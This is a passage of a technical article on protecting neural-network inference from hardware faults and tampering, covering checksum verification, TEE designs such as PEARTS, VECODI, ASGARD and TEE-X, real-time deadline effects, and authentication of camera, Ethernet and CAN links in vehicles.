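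With the matrices from the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the extra row of A is (4, 6):

- Extra row of the product: (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72)
- Column sums of C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]: (62, 72)

If a faulty circuit returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73 instead of 72 and the check fails. An extra column in B, containing the sum of each row, locates the error. Multiplying A by this column gives (41, 93), but the second row of the faulty result adds up to 94. The wrong number must be in the second row and second column, and subtracting 1 corrects it without repeating the multiplication.

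For two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, the extra row and column add about 0.05% to the number of scalar multiplications. The program also has to add up the results, and on a GPU, the way it submits this work can affect the running time more than the arithmetic does. If each of the 181 matrix multiplications in the earlier decoding test needed a separate kernel to check it, every step would take at least 2.2 ms longer on a protected B200. The checks should therefore be part of the matrix multiplication kernels or of the same CUDA graph as those kernels.

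The method also detects a changed weight if the program computed the weights' checksums when it loaded the model. If the program instead computes the checksums from the weights in memory just before each multiplication, they will match the corrupted weights and the check will pass.

Checks on floating-point results need a tolerance for rounding, but a bit flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311 is still easy to detect. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with an invalid number (NaN) is false, so a program that raises an alarm only when the difference is greater than the tolerance will miss the error. It should instead accept a result only when the difference is within the tolerance.

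### Wrong arithmetic and duplicated processors

A chip can pass its factory tests and still give wrong results for certain numbers, temperatures or voltages. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the chip reports no error. ECC does not detect these errors. In a data centre with many thousands of chips, even a rare defect is likely to affect some of them.

An operator can look for defective chips by sending the model test inputs with known answers. Suppose a fault affects one inference in 1,000 at random. At one test a second, a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3,000 tests, or 50 minutes. In that time, a car's detector would process 45,000 images and get about 45 of them wrong. Test inputs are useful for removing defective chips from a data centre, but too slow to protect individual decisions. Algorithm-based fault tolerance can catch an error during the inference in which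 it occurs, but only in linear operations such as matrix multiplication.

Repeating the inference on the same chip covers every operation and exposes a momentary fault, but a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer twice. Running it on a second chip exposes both kinds of fault but needs twice the hardware. The two chips should run the same software and perform operations in the same order, or rounding differences will cause false alarms.

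Safety-critical controllers often use lockstep processors, in which two cores run the same instructions and a circuit continuously compares their outputs. One core usually runs a few clock cycles behind the other, so that a voltage spike doesn't cause the same error in both. The comparison adds almost no delay and finds a difference within a few cycles, but it needs a second core and the power to run it. A mismatch between two cores doesn't show which one is wrong, so the controller has to restart or switch to a fallback. Adding a third core lets the circuit use the output that at least two cores agree on.

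Lockstep cores run the same program and read the same memory, so a corrupted weight or malicious instruction can give both the same wrong answer, which comparing their outputs won't catch. They therefore still need ECC and checks on their software. Duplicating a large accelerator is expensive, so a car's designer might use lockstep cores for the brake controller and checksums for the neural network that detects pedestrians.

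### How often to check

If a server scans all its weights once every T seconds, a changed weight can stay in use for up to T seconds before the scan finds it. Scanning a model of S bytes from memory that delivers B bytes per second uses a fraction S / (B × T) of the memory bandwidth. The table applies this to a hypothetical 60 GB language model that produces a token for each user every 15 ms on a GPU with 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

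| Time between scans | Share of memory bandwidth | Tokens per user before detection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 10% | 13 |
| 1 s | 2% | 67 |
| 10 s | 0.2% | 667 |

A complete scan takes 20 ms, so running it all at once would make a token late every time. The server can avoid this by checking a small part of the model during each step. If it completes one scan per second, each part takes about 0.3 ms.

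Checking weights as the model uses them limits the exposure to one inference and avoids a second read from memory, but it requires changes to the multiplication kernels. It also stops an attacker from evading detection by changing a weight just after one scan and restoring it before the next. Whichever method the operator chooses, the GPU's program code needs checking too, because the attack in GPUBreach altered a library instruction and left every weight intact.

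### Checks that an attacker can satisfy

Like ECC, plain sums and checksum rows use no secret. They are suited to detecting random faults, and they make a Rowhammer attack harder because the attacker has little control over which bits flip. But an attacker who can write freely to memory can replace both the weights and the stored sums.

Checksum rows and columns fail in a similar way if the attacker controls the accelerator. Changing C from [[19, 22], [43, 50]] to [[20, 21], [42, 51]] makes all four numbers wrong, but the columns still add up to 62 and 72, and the rows to 41 and 93. Freivalds' check, with its secret vector, would almost certainly catch this change.

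| Check | Changed weight | Wrong arithmetic | Attacker who can rewrite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Corrects one flip, detects two | No | No |
| Plain group sums | Yes, unless changes cancel | No | No |
| Group sums with secret multipliers | Almost always | No | Yes, if multipliers and sums stay secret |
| Checksum row from verified weights | Yes, above the rounding tolerance | Linear operations only | No |
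| Lockstep cores | No | Yes, unless both cores fail alike | No |

Both the multipliers and the group sums have to stay secret. If the server uses the same 512 multipliers for every group, an attacker who knows the weights and about 512 of the sums can solve for the multipliers. A MAC avoids this weakness because its tags do not reveal the key, but it takes more computation.

The key must also be stored where the attacker cannot read it. University of Toronto Mississauga reports that GPUBreach could steal cryptographic keys while they were briefly in GPU memory, so a key stored next to the weights offers little protection against this attack. A TEE on the main processor can hold the key, but it must then fetch the weights from the GPU over the link between them. At 10 GB/s, reading 60 GB takes 6 seconds and competes with requests for that link.

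The TEE could check a random 1% of the groups each second, using about 6% of the link's capacity. It would have a 95% chance of finding a single changed group within about five minutes. Checking the groups in a fixed order would find a lasting change within 100 seconds, but an attacker who learned the order could restore each group just before it was checked. With either method, a GPU under the attacker's control could send the original weights to the TEE and calculate with different ones. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because it tests the results the GPU returns.

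## Meeting deadlines on phones, vehicles and microcontrollers

A GPU in a data centre often runs only the model. The small processors in phones, cars and industrial machines usually run several programs, some of which control motors or brakes. A security check that delays the model by an acceptable amount can still make another program miss its deadline.

### TrustZone's two worlds

Many of these devices use TrustZone, which divides an Arm processor into a Secure World and a Normal World. The operating system and ordinary programs run in the Normal World, while a few sensitive services, such as key storage and attestation, run in the Secure World. The hardware blocks Normal World code from reading secure memory. On microcontrollers, which are small, cheap single-chip computers, Normal World code can enter the Secure World only at approved points, so it cannot jump into the middle of a routine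 that handles a key.

The Secure World has little memory. Moon, Kim and colleagues report in *ASGARD* that phones typically reserve 10 to 32 MB for it, because apps cannot use the reserved memory. The accelerator usually stays in the Normal World to keep it available to apps, so a model in the Secure World has to run on the main processor. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) used a microcontroller with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. On microcontrollers like this one, secure software can reassign memory between the two worlds while the device runs.

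Both worlds share the processor. Normally an interrupt, a signal from a timer or device, can make the processor pause one program and run another. Some secure services turn interrupts off while they work, and on a single-core chip nothing else can then run. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* that this stops malware from interfering. Malware that could interrupt attestation could move itself from memory the service has not yet hashed to memory it has already hashed. If it could interrupt an update, it could alter the half-installed code.

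### How long a task may have to wait

A real-time operating system, or RTOS, usually gives each task a fixed priority and runs the most urgent task that is ready. If each run of a task must finish before the next one begins, the longest time from the moment the task is ready until it finishes is

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / T_j⌉ × C_j.

C is the task's own worst-case execution time. B, the blocking time, is the longest that lower-priority work can hold the processor without interruption. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs for up to C_j every T_j. The brackets mean rounding up, which gives the number of times task j can start during R. Since R appears on both sides, the designer starts with R = C + B and recalculates until the value stops changing.

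Suppose a steering controller needs 2 ms of processor time every 10 ms and must finish before its next run. It has the highest priority, so the sum is zero. A less urgent task sometimes calls a secure service that turns interrupts off. In the worst case, the call begins just before the controller is ready to run:

- With a 3 ms call: R = 2 + 3 = 5 ms, and the controller meets its deadline.
- With a 9 ms call: R = 2 + 9 = 11 ms, and the controller is 1 ms late.

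If the 9 ms call happens once an hour, it takes up only 0.00025% of the processor's time, so measuring average overhead would show nothing. The controller misses its deadline only if it becomes ready during the first millisecond of the call. With random timing, this happens in about one call in ten, or once every ten hours. The formula reveals this problem, which an hour-long test would probably miss.

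Adding a more urgent task can lower the limit on secure calls. Suppose another task needs 1 ms every 5 ms. With the 3 ms call, the calculation for the steering controller goes from 5 ms to 6 ms and then settles at 7 ms, because the urgent task can run twice in that time. The controller would still meet its deadline with a secure call of up to 6 ms. The urgent task would miss its deadline if the call took longer than 4 ms, so 4 ms becomes the limit for every uninterruptible call on this processor.

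### Clocks that stop during a secure call

A long secure call can also make later tasks start at the wrong time. Many RTOSs keep time by counting regular timer interrupts, called ticks. While interrupts are off, the hardware can remember one waiting tick, but it discards the rest. If a call lasts A, ticks come every T and the last one came φ before the call began, then

lost ticks = ⌊(φ + A) / T⌋ − 1,

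where the brackets mean rounding down and the result is never less than zero. With a 1 ms tick, a 9 ms call that starts 0.4 ms after a tick loses ⌊9.4⌋ − 1 = 8 ticks. The RTOS clock is then 8 ms behind, so the controller's next scheduled run may start 8 ms late even though the secure call is over.

Joia Neto and colleagues measured the lost time on an Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller with a 0.1 ms tick, using two common RTOSs.

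| Secure service | Time lost on FreeRTOS | Time lost on Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting 256 KB of program memory | 238 ms | 202 ms |
| Installing a 128 KB update | 2,910 ms | 2,917 ms |

The clock loses almost the full length of the call because it counts only one of the ticks during that time. A car at 100 km/h travels about 81 metres in 2.9 seconds. Short calls also matter if they are frequent. When the Secure World checked every memory access or change in a program's flow, the clock fell steadily further behind while the program ran.

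The proposed solution lets the Secure World handle the ticks during a call. A short routine counts each tick in 120 processor cycles on FreeRTOS and 172 on Zephyr. At 110 MHz and 10,000 ticks a second, the FreeRTOS routine uses about 1.1% of the processor's time during the call. When the service finishes, the Secure World updates the RTOS's records in a single pass, waking overdue tasks and advancing its timers. It also checks that every pointer it follows leads to Normal World memory, because a compromised RTOS could supply a false one. The solution kept the clock correct to within one tick in every test and added 118 lines of trusted code for FreeRTOS or 280 for Zephyr. The RTOS needs no changes, but the Secure World needs the addresses of the RTOS's records, so a developer must check them after each RTOS update.

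To see the effect on a machine, Joia Neto and colleagues modelled a DC motor whose controller runs every 20 ms. In one test, a 19 ms secure call fell between two runs. Without the correction, the next run started 19 ms late and the motor's position was off by up to 3.2 degrees. With the correction, the motor behaved as if there had been no call. They describe the uncorrected motors as unstable, although the reported figures show poorer tracking rather than a complete loss of control.

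A long call can block the controller even when its clock is correct. The motor test worked because the 19 ms call fitted into the gap between two runs. Attesting 256 KB takes more than 200 ms, so the controller would still miss about ten runs. Joia Neto and colleagues also distinguish keeping correct time from avoiding blocking, and leave scheduling to the designer.

### Running urgent tasks in the Secure World

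RT-TEE, a 2022 design for machines that control physical processes, runs urgent tasks in the Secure World under a small trusted scheduler. According to Joia Neto and colleagues, TrustZone's timers let these tasks interrupt untrusted code. A compromised operating system therefore cannot deny them processor time by refusing to schedule them or by turning off its own interrupts. RT-TEE also protects their access to input and output devices, because malware could otherwise block commands from, for example, a brake controller.

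In the response-time formula, Normal World software no longer adds to B for the protected tasks. But the protected tasks have higher priority than everything in the Normal World, so the designer still has to include their running time in the response times of Normal World tasks. The urgent code and the scheduler also become part of the TCB. This design suits a short emergency-braking routine better than a large pedestrian detector, which may not fit in secure memory.

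### PEARTS and proof of execution

A proof of execution usually requires the function to run without interruption, so that other software can't change its data halfway through. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which removes this requirement. PEARTS was built for an STM32L552 microcontroller with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 core and unmodified FreeRTOS.

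While the proven task runs, its memory belongs to the Normal World. When an interrupt arrives, the Secure World takes over that memory, saves the task's registers and lets the other code run. It reverses these steps before the task continues. FreeRTOS cannot schedule code in secure memory directly, so it schedules a shadow task, a stand-in that prompts the Secure World to resume the real one.

In PEARTS, the Secure World records when and why each interruption happened, and whether other code tried to touch the task's memory or devices. The final report contains a hash of the task's code, the verifier's random number, the logs, the output and a MAC. The verifier can reject a result if the task paused for too long. PEARTS therefore detects delays caused by a malicious RTOS, whereas RT-TEE tries to prevent them.

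When other code interrupts the proven task, PEARTS adds at most 119 cycles (1.1 µs) before that code starts and at most 85 cycles on the return to the task. The whole task took 10.6 to 19.8% longer when it ran alone, and up to 26.8% longer alongside eight others. Interruptions explain little of this, because even 1,000 a second, at 204 extra cycles each, would take up only 0.2% of the processor's time. The rest probably comes from work that PEARTS does once per run, such as hashing the code and preparing the report, which adds at most 0.21 ms. If so, the percentage would be smaller for a neural network that runs for a second. The test programs, such as a GPS parser and a temperature sensor, were much simpler than a neural network.

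A 26.8% overhead raises the steering controller's execution time from 2 to 2.54 ms. Preparing a report would block other tasks for only 0.13 ms, even if the RTOS could not interrupt PEARTS during that time. Both delays fit easily within a 10 ms deadline, but the 9 ms call would cause a missed deadline despite its tiny average overhead. The trusted code has 569 lines, including the cryptography.

### REPOSE and tolerable misses

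Some machines can miss an occasional deadline safely. A heavy robot arm, for example, barely changes course in 10 ms, so its controller may be able to repeat the last command. Engineers describe this tolerance as the maximum number of deadlines, m, that a task may miss in any k consecutive runs. A hard deadline is the case where m is zero.

*REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) uses this tolerance to make time for security work. When a detector reports that a task is behaving strangely, REPOSE can clear the task's cached data, restart the task, or do both. It first checks whether each option would make any task late and, if so, whether that task is allowed to miss another deadline. With m = 2 and k = 20, a task that has missed one of its last 20 deadlines can miss one more. If no option passes this check, REPOSE raises an alarm and leaves the decision to the operator.

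REPOSE's calculation was tested on 5,000 artificial sets of ten tasks, with periods of 10 to 100 ms. At 80% processor load, the "feasibility overhead" was 0.06% when tasks could miss some deadlines and 29% when they could miss none. This overhead reflects how often security work fails to fit into the schedule, not how much slower the tasks run. The 0.06% result depends partly on the test's assumptions that tasks can miss two deadlines in 20 and have so far missed about one, which usually leaves room for another. REPOSE does not use a TEE and has not run on a real device.

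If the steering controller can safely miss two of every 20 deadlines, it can tolerate two 9 ms secure calls within 200 ms, but not attestation that makes about 20 runs late in a row. Each 9 ms call makes at most one run late. The designer also has to show from the physics of the machine that two misses are safe, even when they are consecutive.

### VECODI's third environment

VECODI proves which model produced an answer on a microcontroller, without putting the model in the Secure World. It creates a third environment, called Shangri-La, in ordinary memory. Code there has more protection than the Normal World but cannot reach the Secure World's keys. An inference takes these steps:

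1. The model's maker installs a program that contains both the sensor driver and the inference code. Some of the model's layers stay encrypted in storage.
2. The Secure World checks the hash of the program and the unencrypted layers, decrypts the others, and marks all of this memory as secure.
3. A user sends a signed request with a counter that increases each time. The Secure World checks the signature, the counter and the number of inferences the maker has allowed.
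4. The Secure World turns interrupts off, opens the memory to the Normal World and starts the program there. The program reads the sensor and runs the model.
5. The Secure World erases the program's working memory, makes the rest secure again and turns interrupts back on.
6. It signs a statement that identifies the program, model, settings, counter and output.

In step 4, the protected memory is open to the Normal World, but no other software can run and access it. This is safe only on a single-core chip, because a second core could read the memory at the same time.

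The proof covers input capture because the sensor driver is part of the signed program, so malware cannot run the model on an old image and present the result as current. The verifier does not need to see the image, which protects the privacy of the person in front of the camera. The proof begins where the chip reads the sensor, so it does not show that the camera is genuine.

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on the same type of chip as PEARTS, with a small image classifier of 76 KB.

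| Operation | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a user | 457 ms | Once per permission |
| Setting up Shangri-La | 77 ms | Once per session |
| Running an inference | 1,161.76 ms | Every inference |
| Signing the proof | 230 ms | Every proven inference |
| Removing Shangri-La | 3 ms | Once per session |

The same inference in the Normal World took 1,160.93 ms, so VECODI added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%. Kiri and colleagues leave the signature out of this comparison because an ordinary system would also have to sign its answers. VECODI adds about 231 ms, or 20%, compared with a system that signs nothing. PEARTS uses a MAC instead of a signature and needed at most 0.13 ms to finish its whole report, partly because the chip has built-in hashing circuits. But only someone with the secret key can check a MAC, so the maker might have to check every proof itself.

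The percentage is so small partly because the inference takes 1,162 ms. This is too slow for braking, and the inference blocks every other task for most of that time. The 1,162 ms appears to include checking the user's signature, which happens before interrupts are turned off. Authorising a user, which also involves checking a signature, takes 457 ms in total. If the two checks take about the same time, interrupts stay off for at least 0.7 seconds. The steering controller would then miss about 70 runs in a row, and the RTOS clock would fall behind by almost 0.7 seconds.

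Kiri and colleagues suggest allowing interrupts by adding an earlier method called ASAP. According to Joia Neto and colleagues, however, ASAP accepts only interrupts that belong to the proven program, so it would not help the steering controller. A developer could instead divide the inference into short pieces and let other tasks run between them. With the 4 ms limit from the earlier example and a fixed overhead of 0.83 ms per piece, each piece would have 3.17 ms for useful work. The inference would need about 26% more processor time, and VECODI would have to preserve the program's working memory between pieces instead of erasing it.

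VECODI's functions add 1,523 lines to the Secure World, compared with 34,865 lines if the inference code ran there. The 1,523 lines exclude Trusted Firmware-M, the existing software on which VECODI runs. The inference program must still be correct for the answer to be right, but a bug in it does not expose the Secure World.

Encrypted storage protects the private layers from someone who copies the flash memory, but the design does not cover side-channel attacks, deliberately induced faults or changes to the hardware. It also does not cover denial of service, so malware can prevent the inference from starting or withhold the result. These limits may be acceptable for a medical sensor whose readings a doctor reviews later, but not for a controller that must act even while under attack.

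### ASGARD and the phone's neural processor

ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues presented in February 2025, protects models on phone-class chips while keeping the accelerator available. It runs the model in a protected virtual machine instead of TrustZone's Secure World. A small trusted hypervisor, based on the Linux protection system pKVM, isolates this machine from the phone's main operating system. The hypervisor also gives the machine direct access to the neural processor and uses an IOMMU to control which memory that processor can reach. The manufacturer's closed-source driver works without changes because the virtual machine looks like ordinary hardware to it.

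Leaving the protected virtual machine takes time. The neural processor sends an interrupt whenever it reaches an operation it does not support, and each interrupt forces an exit because the phone's main operating system handles it. ASGARD reorders and regroups the work so that several exits become one.

Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD on a Rockchip RK3588S running Android. For SSD-MobileNetV1, an object detector, grouping the work cut the number of exits from 13 to 2. The protected model then ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one, the best result among the models tested. Since protection does not speed up arithmetic, the gain probably comes from the new work plan, which might also speed up an unprotected model. Kiri and colleagues rate ASGARD as failing their goal of low latency, but give no measurement to support that rating.

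The trusted computing base (TCB) includes the hypervisor, TrustZone's secure software and all 17.4 MB of the protected virtual machine's software. ASGARD is designed to stop a compromised operating system from stealing the model, but it does not defend against hardware tampering. The main operating system still handles interrupts, so it can delay an answer.

### TEE-X and smaller matrices

*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) keeps a whole vision transformer, a type of image model, inside TrustZone on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier. This small computer has its own GPU, but TEE-X runs the protected model on the main processor because using the GPU could expose the model's weights.

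To make up for the slower processor, TEE-X replaces each weight matrix W with two thinner ones, A and B. If W has n rows and p columns, A has n rows and h columns, and B has h rows and p columns. Multiplying an input vector by W takes n × p multiplications, while multiplying it by A and then B takes h × (n + p). To match the GPU's time, the designer chooses

h = (n × p) / (n + p) × (GPU time per operation / TEE time per operation).

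For example, if a matrix has 384 rows and 384 columns, and each operation takes four times as long in the TEE, then h = 192 / 4 = 48. The TEE does 36,864 multiplications instead of 147,456, so it finishes in about the same time as the GPU. TEE-X makes h larger for the layers that affect accuracy most and smaller for the others, then retrains the model. It also uses processor instructions that work on four numbers at once.

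Wilson and colleagues report that TEE-X matched the GPU's latency for some configurations when images arrived one at a time. The GPU is faster with larger batches because it can process several images at once. The comparison favors the TEE because the GPU runs the original model, and the smaller matrices used in TEE-X would speed up the GPU too. The result still matters for a camera that sends one frame at a time, provided the smaller model is accurate enough. A carmaker would have to repeat safety testing on the smaller model because its answers can differ from the original's.

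### Choosing between the three designs

| | VECODI | ASGARD | TEE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Microcontroller with 256 KB of memory | Phone-class chip with a neural processor | Small computer with a GPU, which the protected model does not use |
| Protected parts | Sensor reading, program, model and result; secrecy of the encrypted layers | Whole model, including while the neural processor uses it | Whole model and its intermediate results |
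| Main trusted code | 1,523 lines plus existing secure firmware; inference program for a correct answer | Hypervisor, TrustZone's secure software and a 17.4 MB virtual machine | TrustZone's secure software and all inference code |
| Reported latency | 0.83 ms added to 1,161 ms, without the signature | 1.36% lower in the best case | Equal to the GPU for some configurations with single images |

VECODI protects integrity over the longest part of the path from sensor to answer. TEE-X receives the image and returns the result through memory that the ordinary operating system can change. An attacker could therefore replace the picture of a pedestrian with an empty road while leaving the model intact. ASGARD and TEE-X suit an app whose owner mainly wants to keep the model secret, while VECODI's proof suits a slow sensor whose readings someone else must trust.

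None of these latency figures is a worst-case execution time. VECODI's, for example, is an average over 100 runs. A vehicle designer who needs a guaranteed response can run the brake controller on a separate processor, where neither the model nor its protection can block it. If the detector's output is late, the controller can still slow the car.

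## Protecting sensor data and the resulting action

A TEE or confidential GPU protects a model only inside the chip and its memory. In a car with automatic braking, the camera image reaches the chip over one cable, and the braking request leaves over another. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the image before it reaches the chip, even an intact model will report an empty road. An attacker can also change the braking request after it leaves the chip, so that the car does not brake even though the model detected the pedestrian. MACs and counters can protect both links, but they cannot stop a compromised program from sending a dangerous command with a valid MAC, so some designs also check the commands themselves.

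### From the camera to the brakes

A camera frame leads to a braking command in these steps:

1. The image sensor sends raw pixels to the main processor, sometimes through bridge chips that combine several cameras.
2. An image-processing circuit corrects the colours, scales the picture and stores it in memory.
3. The accelerator runs the pedestrian detector.
4. The detector's program sends a braking request over the car's network.
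5. The brake controller drives the actuator, the motor or valve that applies the brakes.

For the first step, most cameras use CSI-2, a link standard from the MIPI Alliance, an industry group. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, warns that standard CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixels. Someone with access to the circuit board can use an ordinary video adapter to feed in a recording from a laptop. If the device signs images only after they arrive, it puts a valid signature on the fake video. VECODI's proof of input capture has the same gap.

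The sensor therefore has to compute the tag itself, with a key that an attacker cannot extract. Jang notes that a security firm once extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras.

The sensor's tag covers the raw pixels, which step 2 changes, so the processor has to check the tag before that step. It then has to keep the picture in protected memory, because malware could otherwise swap the picture after a successful check. Jang's design puts both the check and the image processing in a TEE. A valid tag does not rule out a deceptive scene, such as a stop sign with a patch on it.

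### Authentication on the camera link

MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* describes an extension of CSI-2 intended first for cars. At start-up, the sensor and the processor authenticate with certificates or a shared key and agree on session keys. The sensor then adds MACs to its data, and the processor checks them. The bridge chips between the two don't hold the session keys, so they cannot alter pixels undetected.

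Carmakers also have a legal reason to protect this link. According to *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2024), a United Nations regulation requires vehicle makers to address threats that include replaced sensors and manipulated sensor data. The regulation applies to road vehicles sold in 64 countries.

The framework has two sets of algorithms. One uses AES-CMAC, which processes data blocks one after another, and suits simple sensors that produce less than about 2 Gbit/s. The other uses AES-GMAC, which can process several blocks at once, and suits faster sensors with dedicated circuits. A camera that sends 1920 × 1080 pixels at 12 bits each, 30 times a second, produces 0.75 Gbit/s. At 3840 × 2160 pixels, it produces 3 Gbit/s and needs the AES-GMAC set.

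An attacker who cannot change the pixels might still set the exposure so low that the sensor sends a black picture that is still authentic. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports that a specification from December 2025 adds integrity protection to the channel that carries such settings. MIPI also planned an optional mode for 2026 that halves the handshake operations needed before secure video starts. This would help a reversing camera, which has to show a picture soon after the driver starts the car.

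### Counters, timestamps and delayed frames

Including a counter in the data covered by the sensor's authentication tag stops replay, as version numbers do for memory. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) describes a camera design that computes a MAC for each frame and uses an event counter as its timestamp. Such a counter shows the order of events but not how long ago they happened.

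An attacker can delay frames instead of repeating them, and the counters will still rise by one each time. Suppose frames normally arrive every 33 ms and the attacker holds each one 1 ms longer than the last. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists a timeout monitor for lost data, but a 50 ms timeout would never trigger because the gap between frames is only 34 ms. After 500 frames, or 17 seconds, the picture is half a second old, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 14 metres.

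To detect this, the sensor can include the capture time in the data the tag covers, and the receiver can reject frames older than a set limit. Their clocks must then agree. If an uninterruptible secure call has left the receiver's clock 200 ms behind, as in the attestation tests on microcontrollers, the receiver will accept frames that are 200 ms too old.

### How long it takes to authenticate a frame

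A frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels at 12 bits each contains 3.1 MB:

1920 × 1080 × 12 / 8 = 3,110,400 bytes

Computing the frame's tag takes about 3.1 ms at 1 GB/s and 0.3 ms at 10 GB/s. If the sensor and the receiver each wait for the whole frame before they start, the slower speed adds 6.2 ms, which is more than the 1.7 ms the vision system in the earlier example had to spare.

Hardware can hide most of this delay by computing the tag while the pixels pass through. At 2 Gbit/s, the frame takes 12.4 ms to transfer. A circuit that handles 1 GB/s works four times as fast as the pixels arrive, so it has only the last few bytes left to process when the transfer ends. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* claims that the company's circuit protects CSI-2 traffic at full speed without adding latency. Synopsys sells the circuit, but the figures above make a very small delay plausible.

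Authentication delays video if the circuit cannot keep up with the frame rate. Jang's prototype needed about 10 million clock cycles to tag one frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that would take a 300 MHz clock, which was faster than the design could run on that FPGA. This result shows that this one circuit was too slow, but it doesn't support Jang's broader conclusion that general-purpose FPGAs cannot authenticate high-resolution video in real time. The circuit spent roughly 45 to 70 cycles on each 16-byte block, depending on the pixel format. AES-128 has ten rounds, so a circuit that completes one round per cycle would need about 11 cycles per block and a clock of well under 100 MHz.

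### Covering only part of the frame

MIPI's framework also lets a sensor protect only part of each frame, and the designer can change the level of protection from one frame to the next. Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who co-chair MIPI's security group, recommend this to limit data overhead, power and heat. At 1 GB/s, protecting 10% of the pixels takes 0.3 ms instead of 3.1 ms.

If the tag covers only a fixed tenth of the rows, an attacker who knows which rows these are can change the other 90% without affecting the tag. With a lens that sees 60 degrees across, a pedestrian 100 metres away is about 28 rows tall, and the attacker may be able to erase the pedestrian from all the uncovered rows. If the sensor instead chose a secret random tenth for every frame, the chance that all 28 rows were uncovered would be 0.9^28, or about 5%. Changes to fewer rows would escape detection more often. Partial coverage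 is reasonable for areas that cannot affect the model's decision, such as the car's own bonnet, but the designer has to show that they do not affect it.

### Ethernet and older vehicle buses

The braking request travels over the car's network. On Ethernet, the MACsec standard adds a packet number and a tag to each packet. OPEN Alliance's *Automotive MACsec Specification* (2025) adapts MACsec to cars. It requires a mode that provides integrity without encryption, and it lets devices leave an 8-byte identifier out of every packet. The remaining header and tag take 24 bytes, or 1.6% of a 1,500-byte packet. If the network also carries the 3.1 MB camera frame, sending it at 1 Gbit/s takes 24.9 ms, and MACsec adds about 0.4 ms.

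MACsec protects each link separately. A switch checks the incoming packet and computes a new tag for the next link, so a compromised switch can change the contents before it computes the new tag. MIPI's tags cover the whole path from the sensor to the processor that uses the image. A car can use both, since MACsec also protects traffic unrelated to cameras.

Texas Instruments' *DP83TC818S-Q1* (2024) describes an Ethernet chip that uses MACsec to protect traffic in both directions at "line rate", and Renesas' *Automotive MACsec Introduction* (2025) uses the same term for hardware MACsec in general. Hardware that runs at line rate keeps up with the link, but it can still delay every packet by a fixed amount. The numbered requirements in OPEN Alliance's specification set no limit on that delay. A receiver that holds a 1,500-byte packet until its tag arrives adds 12 microseconds at 1 Gbit/s,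 so three links would add 36 microseconds. This is negligible for a camera with 33 ms between frames, but it takes up about 4% of a 1 ms control loop.

MACsec can also run in software. *Zero Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Networks Utilizing Automotive Ethernet* (Blåberg Kristoffersson, 2022) tested it alongside IPsec, which protects internet packets, on a bench modelled on a driverless truck's network. Neither increased latency substantially, but both used a lot of processor time. According to AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises vehicle software, MACsec hardware takes most of this work off the processor.

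Many brake and steering controllers still use CAN, an older and slower bus that MACsec does not cover, as Microchip's *How MACsec Protects the Vehicles of the Future* explains. A classic CAN message holds only 64 bits of data. *CINNAMON* (2021) describes how AUTOSAR's Secure Onboard Communication adds a counter or other freshness value and a shortened message authentication code (MAC). If a message carries 8 bits of the counter and a 24-bit MAC, 32 bits remain for the command. The receiver stores the full counter and works out the missing bits from the 8 it receives.

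A random guess at a 24-bit tag has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being correct. At 500 kbit/s, a CAN message takes about 0.25 ms, so an attacker who filled the bus with guesses could expect one to pass after about 70 minutes. The receiver would have to reject millions of messages in that time and should raise an alarm long before the end of it. If the command fills all 64 data bits, the sender needs a second message for the MAC, which adds 0.25 ms plus any wait for the bus.

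### Checking commands from a TEE

A valid MAC shows which device sent a command but not whether the command is safe. If malware controls the program that computes the braking request, it can use that program's own software to attach a valid MAC to a false request. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, therefore send commands through TrustZone before they reach a motor. There, a small trusted program checks each command against the machine's state. For a rover that follows a line on the floor, the program accepts a right turn if the rover is to the left of the line and rejects motor speeds outside a set range.

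Each check requires a switch into the Secure World, which took about 66 ms on a Raspberry Pi running Linux. The rover's controller issues four commands every 200 ms, and checking all of them took 261 ms. Hasan and Mohan's system, SCATE, therefore checks a random selection of the commands. With two checks per run, the controller meets its deadline.

SCATE treats the choice of which commands to check as a game. The designer assigns a probability to every possible subset of commands, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, decides which commands to falsify. SCATE calculates the probabilities that give the designer the best result against that response, with more weight on critical commands. For example, with three commands and time for two checks, SCATE might check commands 1 and 2 in 25% of runs, 2 and 3 in 25%, and 1 and 3 in 50%. It would then check command 1 in 75% of runs, command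 2 in 50%, and command 3 in 75%.

Hasan and Mohan tested SCATE on a rover, a drone's flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump, with 1,000 simulated attacks on each. SCATE checked two or three commands per run, at most half of the total. It met the deadline on all four machines and used 30 to 47% less processor time than checking every command, which missed the deadline on all four.

| Machine | Time between runs | Average detection delay | 99th-percentile delay |
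|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 200 ms | 1 run (0.2 s) | 3 runs (0.6 s) |
| Flight controller | 200 ms | 2 runs (0.4 s) | 8 runs (1.6 s) |
| Robot arm | 250 ms | 3 runs (0.75 s) | 12 runs (3 s) |
| Syringe pump | 300 ms | 2 runs (0.6 s) | 8 runs (2.4 s) |

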